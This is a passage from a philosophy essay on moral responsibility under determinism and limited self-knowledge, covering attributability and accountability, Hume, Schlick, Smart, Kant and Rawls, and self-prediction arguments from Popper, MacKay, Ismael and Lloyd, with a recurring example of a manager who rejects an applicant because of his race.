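# Moral responsibility under determinism and limited self-knowledge, in people and in AI systems

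## What moral responsibility requires, and why determinism and poor self-knowledge threaten it

A person is morally responsible for something she did when others can fittingly praise or blame her for it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this requires, and some think nobody meets the requirements. One recurring worry is that a person's acts may follow from causes in place long before her birth. Another is that people often have a poor idea of why they do what they do. Parents, courts and employers still praise and blame people. Philosophers will have to ask the same questions about machines, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, has started to do so.

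### Causing a harm, owing for it and deserving blame

A person can be causally, legally or morally responsible for something. A branch that falls on a car and breaks the window is causally responsible for the damage, but nobody blames it, since branches are not moral agents, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* notes. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini 2013) gives the example of a party guest who knocks over a vase and shatters it. He is causally responsible whether he did it by accident or on purpose. If he did it on purpose, he might also be legally responsible, and a court might make him pay for the vase and add a penalty. The host might also resent him, and if the resentment is fitting, he is morally responsible too.

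Legal liability and moral responsibility can easily occur separately. A legal system may make a firm pay for an employee's mistake when the firm's owners did nothing blameworthy, and a person can betray a friend without breaking any law. But the two are connected. A guest who can show that he never touched a broken vase usually avoids both paying for it and being resented.

A hiring decision can be a harder case than a vase. A manager with one post to fill turns down an applicant and tells him that he has too little experience of leading a team. She sincerely believes this, but she turned him down because of his race. If the same file had come from someone of another race, she would have made an offer. She thinks of herself as treating everyone alike. Psychologists and philosophers call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a false explanation of their own behaviour. The manager plainly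 caused the applicant to lose the job. Whether she or her firm owes him anything in law depends on the statutes and on what he can prove, but whether she is morally responsible depends partly on what one means by moral responsibility.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

The applicant might say that rejecting him shows something ugly about her, demand her reasons, or want her disciplined. Philosophers have a separate word for what each of these complaints presupposes.

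An act is attributable to an agent when it shows what she is like, in a way that bears on her virtues and vices. The philosopher Gary Watson, whose work Tognazzini summarises, gave the example of a vicious criminal who was abused as a child. The man's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses what he stands for, which a squirrel's behaviour cannot do. Still, many people who hear about his childhood pity him and hesitate to condemn him. Watson argues that they are judging two things at once. They attribute the crime to him but doubt that he is accountable for it, where being accountable means deserving resentment, sanctions or punishment. Locking him up purely to keep others safe would not hold him accountable, because it would express no condemnation.

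An agent is answerable for something if others can ask for her reasons and expect her to defend them. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory of moral responsibility needs all three notions. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, argued that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility there is. On her view, a person is responsible for whatever is rationally connected to her judgments about what counts as a reason. It makes sense to demand that she justify an action or a belief, and often even a failure to notice something, because these generally reflect what she takes to matter. Her height does not, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a question about causes. A person can be answerable without being guilty, since criticism is appropriate only if what she did or thought violates some moral norm.

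Shoemaker and Smith disagree about cases like Shoemaker's example of a mother who still loves her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her love reveals a lot about her, but she can offer no reason for it, so it seems attributable to her without her being answerable for it. Smith thinks the mother does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son. A woman who had given him up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel this love. Smith concedes that she sees no rational way to settle who is right about such cases. She takes accountability to be answerability in cases where the agent has violated an obligation to someone.

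An argument against accountability may not rule out answerability, whether the three are separate kinds of responsibility or aspects of one. This matters a good deal when philosophers claim that nobody is responsible for anything.

### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept two requirements for moral responsibility, which Tognazzini traces in outline to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The first, the control condition, is that the agent governed the act in the right way. Nobody is responsible for a muscle spasm, and judges treat a premeditated crime differently from harm a sleepwalker causes, a contrast List uses. Most of the literature is about what counts as "the right way". One candidate is that the agent had alternative possibilities, meaning other options she could have taken. Another is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when there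 is sufficient reason to. Someone under hypnosis might carry out the hypnotist's suggestion whatever the reasons against it, and so would temporarily lack that capacity.

The epistemic condition is that the agent knew, or should have known, what she was doing and why that mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) works through an example. John presses a button on a wall. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To blame him, one would at least want to establish the following:

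- He was aware of what he was doing. If he took the button for a light switch, he was not.
- He was aware of its moral significance: either that it was wrong, or at least of the feature that made it wrong, namely that it would hurt her.
- He was aware of the likely consequences, though philosophers disagree over whether he had to foresee a broken arm or merely harm to somebody.
- He believed that he could do something else that was permissible, such as leaving the button alone. Not everyone accepts this requirement.

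Knowledge is slightly too strong a requirement. Suppose Dorfman poisons his wife's tea with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real. Dorfman's belief that he is poisoning her is true, but he has no good grounds for it, so he does not strictly know it. He is no less guilty for that. Many philosophers therefore require only true belief. They also dispute whether the agent must have the belief in mind when acting. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy for the evening and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy, which suggests that a stored belief can be enough.

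Ignorance is also a poor excuse when the agent is at fault for it. If John threw away the operating booklet unread and ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say he can still be to blame for what happened to Mary's arm, because he is to blame for his ignorance.

### What determinism is

Causal determinism is the thesis that the complete past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, P describes the entire universe at some moment, say 100 million years ago, and L states all the laws of nature. Determinism is true if P and L together entail every truth about what comes later, so that exactly one future is consistent with both. P has to cover the whole universe because distant things can affect what happens here later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the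 example of starlight that reached the solar system only yesterday and can catch a woman's eye tonight, keeping her outside a little longer. A description of only the solar system a month ago would have missed that starlight.

Determinism means that the past fixes the future, whether or not anyone can work out what that future is. People often confuse it with predictability, a confusion the French mathematician Laplace encouraged when he imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. On a frictionless billiard table with a round post in the middle, a ball's starting position and direction fix its entire path. Two shots that start almost identically stay close together while they bounce off the straight cushions, but each hit on the curved post drives them further apart. If each hit multiplies the difference in direction by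 ten, a difference of a millionth of a degree becomes a full degree after six hits, and the two paths soon have nothing in common. The ball's path is fully determined, but nobody could measure the first shot precisely enough to predict it for long. Likewise, a person in a fully deterministic world may be unable to predict her own choice.

Determinism also rules out real randomness, but a deterministic process can still look random. If someone noted every thirty seconds which quarter of a table a moving ball was in, the list would look random. If they noted its position ten times a second on a grid of two-centimetre squares, it would not. Erratic behaviour, in balls or in people, is therefore weak evidence against determinism.

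Fatalism also differs from determinism. It holds that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. If the applicant had been fated to be turned down, he would have been turned down whatever the manager thought of him. Determinism doesn't imply this. Under determinism, her thinking is part of how the past produced the rejection, and if she had thought differently, he might have got the job.

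Nobody knows whether determinism is true. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, the basic laws give only probabilities, but other interpretations are deterministic. Even if particles behave randomly, larger objects, including brains, might still behave almost exactly as they would under deterministic laws, which is enough to raise the same problem for moral responsibility.

### The threat to control, and three positions on it

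The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely, and so nobody satisfies the control condition. The first starts from the premise that acting freely requires that the agent could have done otherwise. If determinism is true, only one future is possible given the past and the laws of nature, so nobody can do otherwise than she does. The second starts from the premise that acting freely requires the agent to be the ultimate source of her act. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for the act existed before she was born, so she is not its ultimate source. This second argument does not rely on the first. Someone persuaded by it would deny that the manager acted freely, even with a dozen options open to her, if she was not the ultimate source of her choice among them.

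Tognazzini points out that the problem may remain even if determinism is false. If nothing in the manager's past, including her own beliefs and values, settles what she decides, her decision starts to look like luck, which is no better a basis for blame than determinism.

Compatibilism is the view that an agent can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists hold that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise in the sense that matters for responsibility. Others accept that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise but hold that responsibility doesn't require it, as long as the act came from the agent's own capacities for weighing reasons.

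Incompatibilists think that determinism would rule out freedom and responsibility. Libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine) are incompatibilists who believe that people are free, so they must hold that determinism is false. They must also explain how an undetermined choice can be something the agent does rather than an accident that happens to her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), sceptics who conclude that nobody is responsible usually mean that nobody has basic desert, which is deserving blame or praise simply for having acted, whatever good the response would do. Older sceptics tended to assert that determinism was true. Most current ones leave that question to physicists and argue that chance would not make people responsible either. A sceptic could still ask the manager why she chose as she did, press her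 for an apology and change how she hires, in order to protect the next applicant and repair things with this one, but could not say that she deserves to suffer for her choice.

In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers ran the best available survey of philosophers' views, published in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of the 1,758 philosophers who answered the question on free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will. Most of the rest were undecided, held some other view or objected to the question. Opinion has changed little since 2009. In a comparison on the survey's results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8% and the denial of free will fell from 12.2% to 10.0%. That comparison uses a narrower set of departments, so its 2020 figures differ slightly from the main ones.

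The 11.2% figure is at best a rough guide to how many philosophers reject basic desert. Only about 23% of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey, and the question was about free will. Most, but not all, philosophers think responsibility requires free will. John Martin Fischer, for example, thinks determinism would take away free will but leave responsibility intact. The figure also doesn't measure how many philosophers would refuse to hold anyone accountable.

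### Not knowing why one acted

Determinism threatens control, while ignorance of one's own motives threatens both control and knowledge. The second threat would remain even if compatibilists or libertarians were right about determinism.

The manager meets part of the knowledge condition, since she knows that she is rejecting the applicant, that he will lose the job and that she could hire him. But she doesn't believe that his race decided it, which is the fact that makes the rejection wrong. She would say she was turning down an inexperienced candidate, and there is nothing objectionable about that. The babysitter's case does not obviously carry over to hers, because he had learned about the allergy and forgotten it, whereas she never formed the belief. She could still meet the "should have known" part of the condition. She could have read the files with the names removed, or asked a colleague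 to score them separately, and if she ought to have done so, her ignorance is at least partly her fault. How much anyone can fairly expect of her depends on how well people can detect their own motives, which psychologists have been testing since the 1970s.

The manager has less control because she can't weigh, or deliberately set aside, a consideration she doesn't notice. She may be perfectly responsive to reasons in general, and a glowing reference might have changed her mind, but something that is no reason at all tipped this decision without entering her deliberation. Tognazzini lists this as a threat separate from determinism: research in social psychology suggests that morally irrelevant features of a situation sway people without their noticing, which casts doubt on their competence to act on moral considerations. The manager still had much more control over the decision than over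 the influence that tipped it, because she could have paused, reread the file or asked for a second opinion, and any of these might have changed the outcome.

Most philosophers treat the epistemic and control conditions as distinct, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists several who make the epistemic condition part of control. On their view, the manager's ignorance matters because it deprives her of control, so they would not count this as two failures.

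Whether the manager is answerable is an even harder question. In a footnote, Smith considers almost exactly this case, in which someone with sincere egalitarian views finds herself treating another person's race as a reason not to hire them. Smith thinks it makes perfect sense to demand a justification from her, because the beliefs a person avows don't settle what she actually treats as a reason. On Smith's reading, Shoemaker thinks a person is answerable only if she is aware of the judgment behind her attitude and endorses it. The manager meets neither condition, since she is unaware of her judgment and would be appalled by it. If Smith is right, the applicant is entitled to ask the manager why she turned him down, even though she will sincerely and fluently give him a false reason.

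## Blame and praise as ways of changing conduct, 1739 to 1961

David Hume thought that people had argued about liberty for so long mainly because they hadn't settled what the word meant. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that determinism leaves people all the freedom that morality needs, and that blame makes no sense unless acts have regular causes in the people who do them. Some later compatibilists went further and gave a forward-looking account of responsibility, in which blame and praise are justified by their effects on future conduct.

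### Hume on liberty and character

Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not to act as one's will decides. For example, a person can stay in her chair if she chooses to stay and walk if she chooses to walk. Anyone who isn't in chains has this power. Thomas Hobbes had given nearly the same definition a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism quotes him as saying that a free man finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. Neither definition requires the will to be uncaused.

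Hume thought people resist the idea that human actions are caused because they imagine that causes force their effects to happen. He argued that we only ever observe one sort of event regularly following another, and that human conduct is regular in the same way. A prisoner with no money for a bribe is as sure that the jailer won't let him out as he is that the walls will hold, and if he tries to escape, he will probably work on the walls rather than the jailer.

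Blame depends on the same regularity. An act is over in a moment, so if it came from nothing lasting in the person, there is nothing left to hold against her. Hume said that a man would then be as innocent after a horrible crime as on the day he was born. This helps to explain why people blame a hasty act less than a planned one, since it is weaker evidence of the agent's character. It also helps to explain why they soften towards an offender who has reformed, since the character that produced the crime has gone.

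Hume's definition of liberty, as it stands, counts too many acts as free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who hallucinates during a psychotic episode. She may do exactly what she wants with nothing in her way, but hardly anyone would say that she acts of her own free will. Acts that are out of character are also a problem for Hume's link between blame and character, because people do blame a mild man who hits someone once in his life. A follower of Hume can say that the blow revealed a disposition nobody had noticed, but if every act reveals a disposition, the link to character no longer excuses anyone.

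### Hobart on undetermined acts

The most forceful version of Hume's argument came from R. E. Hobart, the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller. *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart, 1934) begins with what people say when they reproach themselves. A speaker who says "How selfish of me!" attributes a bad quality to herself as she was when she acted, and implies that the act came from it. Libertarians deny that her character determined the act. Hobart argued that, to the extent they are right, the act is no evidence that she is selfish. He compared it to a choice put into her head by a "freakish demon", or to her legs springing up and carrying her somewhere she didn't want to go. Libertarians want the act to be her own so that they can blame her for it, but their theory makes it something that happens to her.

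Hobart claimed that any indeterminism in the will reduces freedom, though he didn't claim that determinism is true. He also answered the objection that nobody chooses his own character. Hobart said that we blame a man only for what he does, not for making his character, and that to blame him is to say what kind of "act-maker" he is. A man still produces his acts even if something else produced his character, just as trees bear apples even though the earth bears the trees.

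This argument is strong against choices unconnected to a person's reasons, but weaker against a libertarian who thinks that reasons make a choice likely without settling it. Suppose a woman is torn between keeping a promise and taking a better offer, and chance determines which she does. She cares about both, so whatever she does will come from something she cares about. Hobart could reply that chance adds nothing to the credit or blame she deserves, which seems right but doesn't show that the act wasn't hers.

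### What "could have done otherwise" means

If an act has to come from the agent's character, it may seem that she could never have done anything else. In his *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore tentatively answered that to say someone could have done otherwise is often just to say that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This can be true in a deterministic world, where a different choice would still have led to a different act.

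Hobart defended much the same view with more confidence. He held that a power is a kind of law. For example, a man can lift a lamp if it will rise when he grasps it and pulls upward. A man who walks away from a light switch is still able to turn on the light. Hobart thought that "could" applies to the man and not to the wish he happens to have, even though his wish to leave could not have produced any other act.

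Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, granted that Moore's analysis fits some cases. If a man promises to meet a friend at two and breaks his leg at one, the friend excuses him, because he would not have turned up even if he had chosen to. But Campbell, a libertarian, pointed out that the analysis doesn't fit lying. Almost any liar would have told the truth if she had chosen to. Someone who knows this and still wonders whether she could have done otherwise is asking whether she could have *chosen* otherwise.

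The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, so by Moore's test she could have done so. But she couldn't, because she was unable to want to. It doesn't help to add that she would have chosen the blond puppy if she had chosen to make that choice, since she couldn't have chosen that either.

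Most philosophers now think that cases like this refute the simple conditional analysis. But the cases don't show that determinism deprives everyone of the ability to do otherwise. Danielle's incapacity is unusual, and a compatibilist can say that people without such an incapacity are able to choose differently even if determinism is true. The compatibilist then has to explain what the ability to choose consists in, which Moore's formula doesn't do.

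### Schlick and Smart on what blame is for

Moritz Schlick, the central figure of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, thought the puzzle would disappear if people asked what they use the idea of responsibility for. He argued this in a chapter of his *Problems of Ethics*, which appeared in German in 1930. On Campbell's reading, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The laws of a state compel people, because they forbid things that people want to do. The laws of nature only describe what happens, so they compel nobody.
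2. To ask who is responsible for an act is to ask whom to punish or reward for it.
3. Punishment is a form of education. It gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act, and it gives other people a motive not to copy him.
4. The responsible person is therefore the one whose motives punishment or reward can improve.
5. The only people whose motives it can't improve are those who were kept from acting on their own desires, so responsibility requires only freedom from compulsion.

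Schlick distinguished finding the person responsible for an act from finding its original cause. A violent man may have inherited his temper from a great-grandfather, but nobody can measure the great-grandfather's contribution or influence him now.

This account is attractive partly because it gives a common reason for excuses that otherwise seem unrelated. When a cashier hands over money at gunpoint, she has no faulty motive for punishment to correct, but the robber does. Schlick said that an insane person offers no unified point at which a motive could take hold, so threats and promises have no effect on him. However, a severe enough penalty for giving in to robbers might well persuade cashiers to resist them. To excuse the cashier, Schlick would have to add that nobody should want her to risk her life for the money, so the effect of punishment on motives would not fully explain the excuse.

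J. J. C. Smart gave the account its best-known illustration in 1961, when he compared two schoolboys who haven't done their homework (quoted in Jefferson 2019, *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*). Tommy is too stupid to do it, so threats and promises make no difference to him. The other boy is lazy, and may get down to work if he knows that the schoolmaster will punish him. So there is a point in holding the lazy boy responsible, but not Tommy, even if determinism is true and the past has settled what both boys will do, because the schoolmaster's threat is one of the causes of what the lazy boy does.

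Smart knew that ordinary blame contains more than this, and he wanted people to give up the parts that depend on believing in libertarian free will.

### Campbell's objections

Schlick claimed to describe what people ordinarily mean by responsibility. Campbell tested that claim against what people ordinarily say and found four cases where it fails.

- **Animals.** A dog steals the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing it may well stop it from doing so again, but nobody holds the dog morally responsible.
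- **The dead.** Historians blame people who died centuries ago, whose motives nobody can now improve.
- **Bad upbringings.** People blame a criminal less when they learn that he had a terrible childhood. Yet there is no reason to think that punishment works any less well on him.
- **Sincere wrongdoers.** A muddled but conscientious man may do something dangerous because he believes it is his duty. Others might penalise him to make him stop while thinking him in no way wicked, and perhaps even admiring him.

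Schlick could define a responsible person as someone whose motives punishment could *in principle* improve, which would let him count the dead as responsible. Campbell replied that this abandons the idea behind the theory, since Schlick cared about responsibility only as a means of controlling what people do next.

Infants raise the same problem as dogs. A parent can train a one-year-old not to hit by taking her hand away and saying "no", but doesn't think the child is to blame. Some of this counts less against Smart's view than against Schlick's, because Smart was willing to revise ordinary ideas about blame. Still, a revision that removed the difference between blaming someone and training a dog would be hard to accept.

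### Punishing the innocent, and Kant's demand for desert

A firm wants its managers to take more care over hiring. It publicly disciplines one who turned down an applicant on his merits, and lets everyone believe she did it because of his race. The other managers are frightened and become more careful. The firm gets the effect it wants without disciplining any manager who did discriminate. If good effects are what justify blame, it is hard to say what the firm did wrong.

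In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant held that a court may never punish a person merely as a means to some other good, and that it must find him deserving of punishment before considering whether punishing him would be useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes a broadly Kantian view on which blame responds to a person as the free chooser of what she did and so recognises her dignity as a rational agent. On this view, the firm should not blame the innocent manager, because she chose nothing wrong.

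Kant also thought that desert is a reason to punish, even when punishing does nobody any good. If the people of an island were about to disband and scatter, he said, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. Many people who think the firm behaved disgracefully would also think this execution pointless. They can hold that nobody should be punished undeservedly without holding that everyone who deserves punishment must get it, whatever the consequences. Hobart's view was similar. In his main sense of "deserve", a man deserves the punishment that society ought to give him, and Hobart thought that society should punish only to prevent crime. In a secondary sense, a man deserves a penalty if it wouldn't be too severe for his offence, supposing it worked. But if it won't work, Hobart said, society shouldn't impose it.

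In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls gave defenders of the forward-looking view a reply by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. Legislators ask whether a system of punishment does enough good to be worth having. A judge asks whether this defendant broke the law, and may not convict an innocent man even if it would be useful. Someone who thinks that consequences justify the whole system can still insist that judges look only at the past.

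Critics ask why legislators shouldn't then design a system that allows officials to frame people when it would do enough good. Rawls imagined such a system and called it "telishment". He thought it would be a disaster, because nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would be afraid of being next. He was probably right, and his distinction is a big improvement on judging each punishment by its own effects. But it makes the case against framing people depend on how badly the system would turn out, while a Kantian would say that framing an innocent person is wrong even if the system worked well.

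### Blame as training in moral reasons

More recent versions of the forward-looking account use a distinction like Rawls's and also change the aim of blame. Manuel Vargas argued in *Building Better Beings* (2013) that praise and blame are justified because they make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Jefferson explains that, for Vargas, the practice has to do this on the whole and over time. A particular outburst of indignation may change nobody and still be justified as part of a practice that works.

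In 1962 P. F. Strawson complained that earlier theorists had lost sight of the attitudes that blame expresses. In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, McGeer largely accepts the complaint but thinks a better forward-looking account can withstand it. Schlick and Smart thought that only rational agents are proper targets of blame, but they recommended steering those agents with rewards and punishments. McGeer instead sees resentment and similar attitudes as demands that make sense only if the other person can understand and meet them. In work with Philip Pettit that Jefferson describes, she argues that people become more responsive to reasons partly because they expect to have to justify themselves to others. On this view, people can blame each other sincerely, without trying to improve anyone, and their blame may be more effective as a result.

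Jefferson uses these ideas to deal with dogs, infants and the dead. Blame is out of place with dogs and infants because they can't grasp why what they did was wrong. Older children are partly responsible, which is why sensible parents explain more and punish less. Responsibility can't simply increase with how easily others can influence someone, or children would be more responsible than adults. She accepts the surprising conclusion that the dead were blameworthy but, strictly speaking, no longer are. Condemning them still does some good, since living people care about their reputations.

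Vargas and Jefferson disagree about people who could never learn from blame, as some philosophers think is true of psychopaths. Vargas has one theory of why the practice of blaming is justified and another of what makes someone a responsible agent, so he can count such a person as responsible. Jefferson thinks that people are responsible because they can develop as moral agents through blame, so a person who wholly lacks this ability is exempt, though others may still restrain him and call him cruel.

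Jefferson faces another form of the problem of the innocent. If blaming Tommy would impress on the rest of the class that homework matters, that effect might justify blaming him even though he isn't responsible. She answers that in practice blaming someone who isn't responsible doesn't benefit other people's moral agency, but admits that she hasn't fully resolved the issue. Her answer, like Rawls's, depends on facts about human beings. So does the whole revised account, which justifies current ways of blaming people only if they make people more sensitive to moral reasons. Researchers have tested some of the effects of punishment.

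### The manager

When the manager turned the applicant down because of his race, nothing stopped her from hiring him. She had Hume's liberty, and by Moore's test she could have done otherwise. If she would treat the next such applicant the same way, her decision also came from something lasting in her, as Hume and Hobart required. But both also excused people for what they did in ignorance, and she did not know that his race had decided the matter. Hobart might still blame her for carelessness, since he said that a man who knocks something over by accident may be responsible for a careless habit.

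Schlick and Smart would ask whether blame or punishment could change what she does. A penalty for racial discrimination might not, because she sincerely believes that she never discriminates, and in that respect she is like Tommy. A penalty for failing to check her decisions could work much better, as it could for the lazy boy, because she is able to take the names off the files or ask a colleague to score them. The forward-looking account therefore gives a good reason to hold her responsible for not checking and a weaker one to hold her responsible for discriminating. The applicant may well find this unsatisfying, since what he resents is that she rejected him because of his race.

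If the hiring manager retires the next day, Schlick and Smart would have little reason to blame her, except to influence other managers. On the revised accounts, she is still a fitting target because she can learn from blame, even if she never hires anyone again. Vargas and McGeer have a harder problem explaining how blame would teach her anything. If she expects applicants to demand her reasons, she may start comparing files more carefully. Or she may only get better at giving reasons that sound good and that she sincerely believes.

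## Why a determined agent may be unable to predict its own choice, since 1950

Since 1950, philosophers and scientists have argued that some choices could not be predicted even in a fully deterministic world, and that the person choosing may be worse placed than anyone else to predict them. Better measurements would let an observer predict a billiard ball's path for longer, but they wouldn't remove these limits, because the forecaster is part of the same world as the choice, and making or hearing a forecast can change that world. Some writers think this explains why people feel free, and a few think freedom depends on it.

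### Popper's predicting machine

In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), the philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked a doctrine stronger than determinism, which he later called "scientific" determinism. *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) gives his 1982 definition, under which someone inside a closed physical system could predict its state at any future moment to any chosen precision, and could work out beforehand how precisely they needed to know its present state to do so. Popper imagined a machine with complete knowledge of physics and gave three arguments that it could not fully predict itself.

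Two of Popper's arguments, as summarised in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009), concern self-description. If a machine tries to keep a complete record of its own state, each entry changes that state and requires another entry, so the record is never complete. The third argument uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The machine cannot settle whether the information it will hold next week is consistent, and Popper argued that it therefore cannot predict whether it will be able to answer that question next week.

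Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that prints an error message whenever someone asks it a mathematical question, and that anyone could predict that message. They think the other two arguments show only that a machine has limited information about itself. They also note that Popper seems to have admitted that his case was not fully convincing.

Even a sound version of the argument would not refute determinism, because a machine's failure to predict itself doesn't imply that the universe is indeterministic. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reads Popper as drawing that conclusion, and *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) accuses him of confusing determinism with prediction. The biologist John Maynard Smith read Popper more charitably in his review of *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books. In his reading,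 Popper accepted that every event might have a cause and that nobody could refute determinism as a philosophical thesis, and denied only that science gives us reason to believe it.

### MacKay on forecasts the chooser need not believe

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, accepted studying it as a mechanism, as physiologists study the heart or the kidneys, and lectured on the subject in *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay 1959). In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), he argued that a choice could be open for the chooser even if her brain were as mechanical as clockwork.

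Suppose a scientist can read the state of a woman's brain without disturbing it, and calculates that she will accept a job she has been offered. MacKay's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The scientist's calculation starts from a description of her brain before she has heard the forecast.
2. If she comes to believe the forecast, her brain changes, because her beliefs depend on its state.
3. The description is then out of date, and the forecast may be wrong.
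4. The scientist could instead look for a forecast that would come true if she believed it. But the description behind that forecast is accurate only if she does believe it, so she makes no mistake about her brain by rejecting it.

She is therefore not unconditionally bound to accept any forecast of her choice. People who watch her without telling her the original forecast can believe it, and they may well be right to.

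Rummens and Cuypers think MacKay drew too strong a conclusion from this. He counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true when the chooser heard it, whether or not she believed it, which implausibly implies that there are no truths about what people will choose. If the scientist seals in an envelope a forecast that the woman will take the job, and she takes it, the forecast was true all along. MacKay's more modest point still holds, because it concerns what she has reason to believe before she decides.

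Takács uses MacKay's argument to claim that nobody can predict their own decisions. If a woman reads a forecast of her decision, reading it changes her brain, so the calculation behind the forecast no longer applies to her. But this change may not alter her decision. If she badly wants a job, for example, she will probably take it even after reading that she will. The forecast is guaranteed to fail only if the chooser always defies it.

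### The counterpredictive device

It is easy to build a device that does the opposite of whatever forecast is entered into it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red if someone enters "green" and green if they enter "red". Even a computer with unlimited power could not enter a correct forecast.

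Rummens and Cuypers put this as a pair of equations. Let P be the computer's forecast and A what the box does. The computer's task is to make P = A, but the box is wired so that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. More knowledge wouldn't help the computer. Suppose its programmers set it to enter "green" whenever it can't solve the problem. Everyone, including the computer, can then work out that the box will flash red. Yet if the computer enters "red", the box will flash green. The computer could still make a correct forecast if it wrote "red" in a private file instead, and an outside observer could make one if it never reached the box.

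The laws determine both what the computer enters and what the box does in response, but they don't guarantee that the two will match. The box is an ordinary deterministic machine that a programmer could imitate in a few lines of code.

Ismael gives a two-part explanation of how a computer could know the whole past and all the laws yet be unable to deduce what comes next. She first argues that no computer inside the universe could know enough. In a Newtonian world, the laws and a list of past events, however long, don't fix the next flash, because something missing from the list, such as a rock flying towards the box, could change the outcome. The computer would also need to know that the list is complete, and collecting more events can never establish that. In special relativity, no signal can reveal an approaching burst of light before the light itself arrives. This is compatible with determinism,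 which concerns the *total* state of the universe, including the rock and the light.

Second, the past affects the flash only through the computer's own forecast, so to predict the box, the computer would first have to predict its own prediction. Ismael compares this to asking someone, "Is the answer you are about to give 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct, although there is nothing mysterious about which word the person will say.

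Ismael also argues, more contentiously, that nothing in a person's causal past settles a choice until the person makes it. She bases this on relativity, in which there is no objective fact about which very distant events have "already" happened. An incompatibilist can reply that the person has no control over those distant events either, and that those events, together with the person's own past and the laws of nature, still entail what the person will do.

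Philosophers also disagree about what causes the puzzle. Rummens and Cuypers think it arises because a forecast is a physical event in the same world as the thing it describes. Victor Gijsbers, whose view Takács defends, argues that even a disembodied predictor would fail if it used a method the device could also run, because the device could then calculate the forecast and do the opposite. Gijsbers traces the puzzle to a theorem of Alan Turing's, and the physicist Seth Lloyd started from the same theorem.

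### Lloyd's diagonal argument

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever finish. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies this result to "deciders", meaning anything that answers yes-or-no problems by steps a computer could in principle simulate. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics too, so people count as deciders. Some deciders never reach a decision, and Turing's theorem implies that no general method can predict which ones will, let alone what they will decide.

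People don't have for ever, so Lloyd adds a deadline and counts silence at the deadline as "no". Forecasting is now always possible, since one can run a copy of the decider and watch. But he shows that no general method can always deliver its forecast within the deadline:

1. Give every decider and every problem a number. Suppose there is a forecaster that always meets the deadline, and write f(d, k) for its forecast of decider d's answer to problem k.
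2. Build a new decider, the Contrarian. Given problem k, it asks the forecaster how decider k will answer problem k, and gives the opposite answer.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the Contrarian meets the deadline too. It is therefore one of the numbered deciders. Call its number g.
4. Now give the Contrarian problem g. It answers NOT f(g, g). But f(g, g) is the forecast of that very answer, and the forecaster is never wrong. The answer would have to be the opposite of itself.
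5. So there is no such forecaster.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because the Contrarian reverses the answers on the diagonal of a table like this one:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contrarian | no | yes | no |

The Contrarian differs from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on. It therefore can't be on the list. It is a mathematical version of the red and green box. A forecaster with more time could still predict its answers. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who devised this method in 1965, showed that roughly the square of the allotted time is enough.

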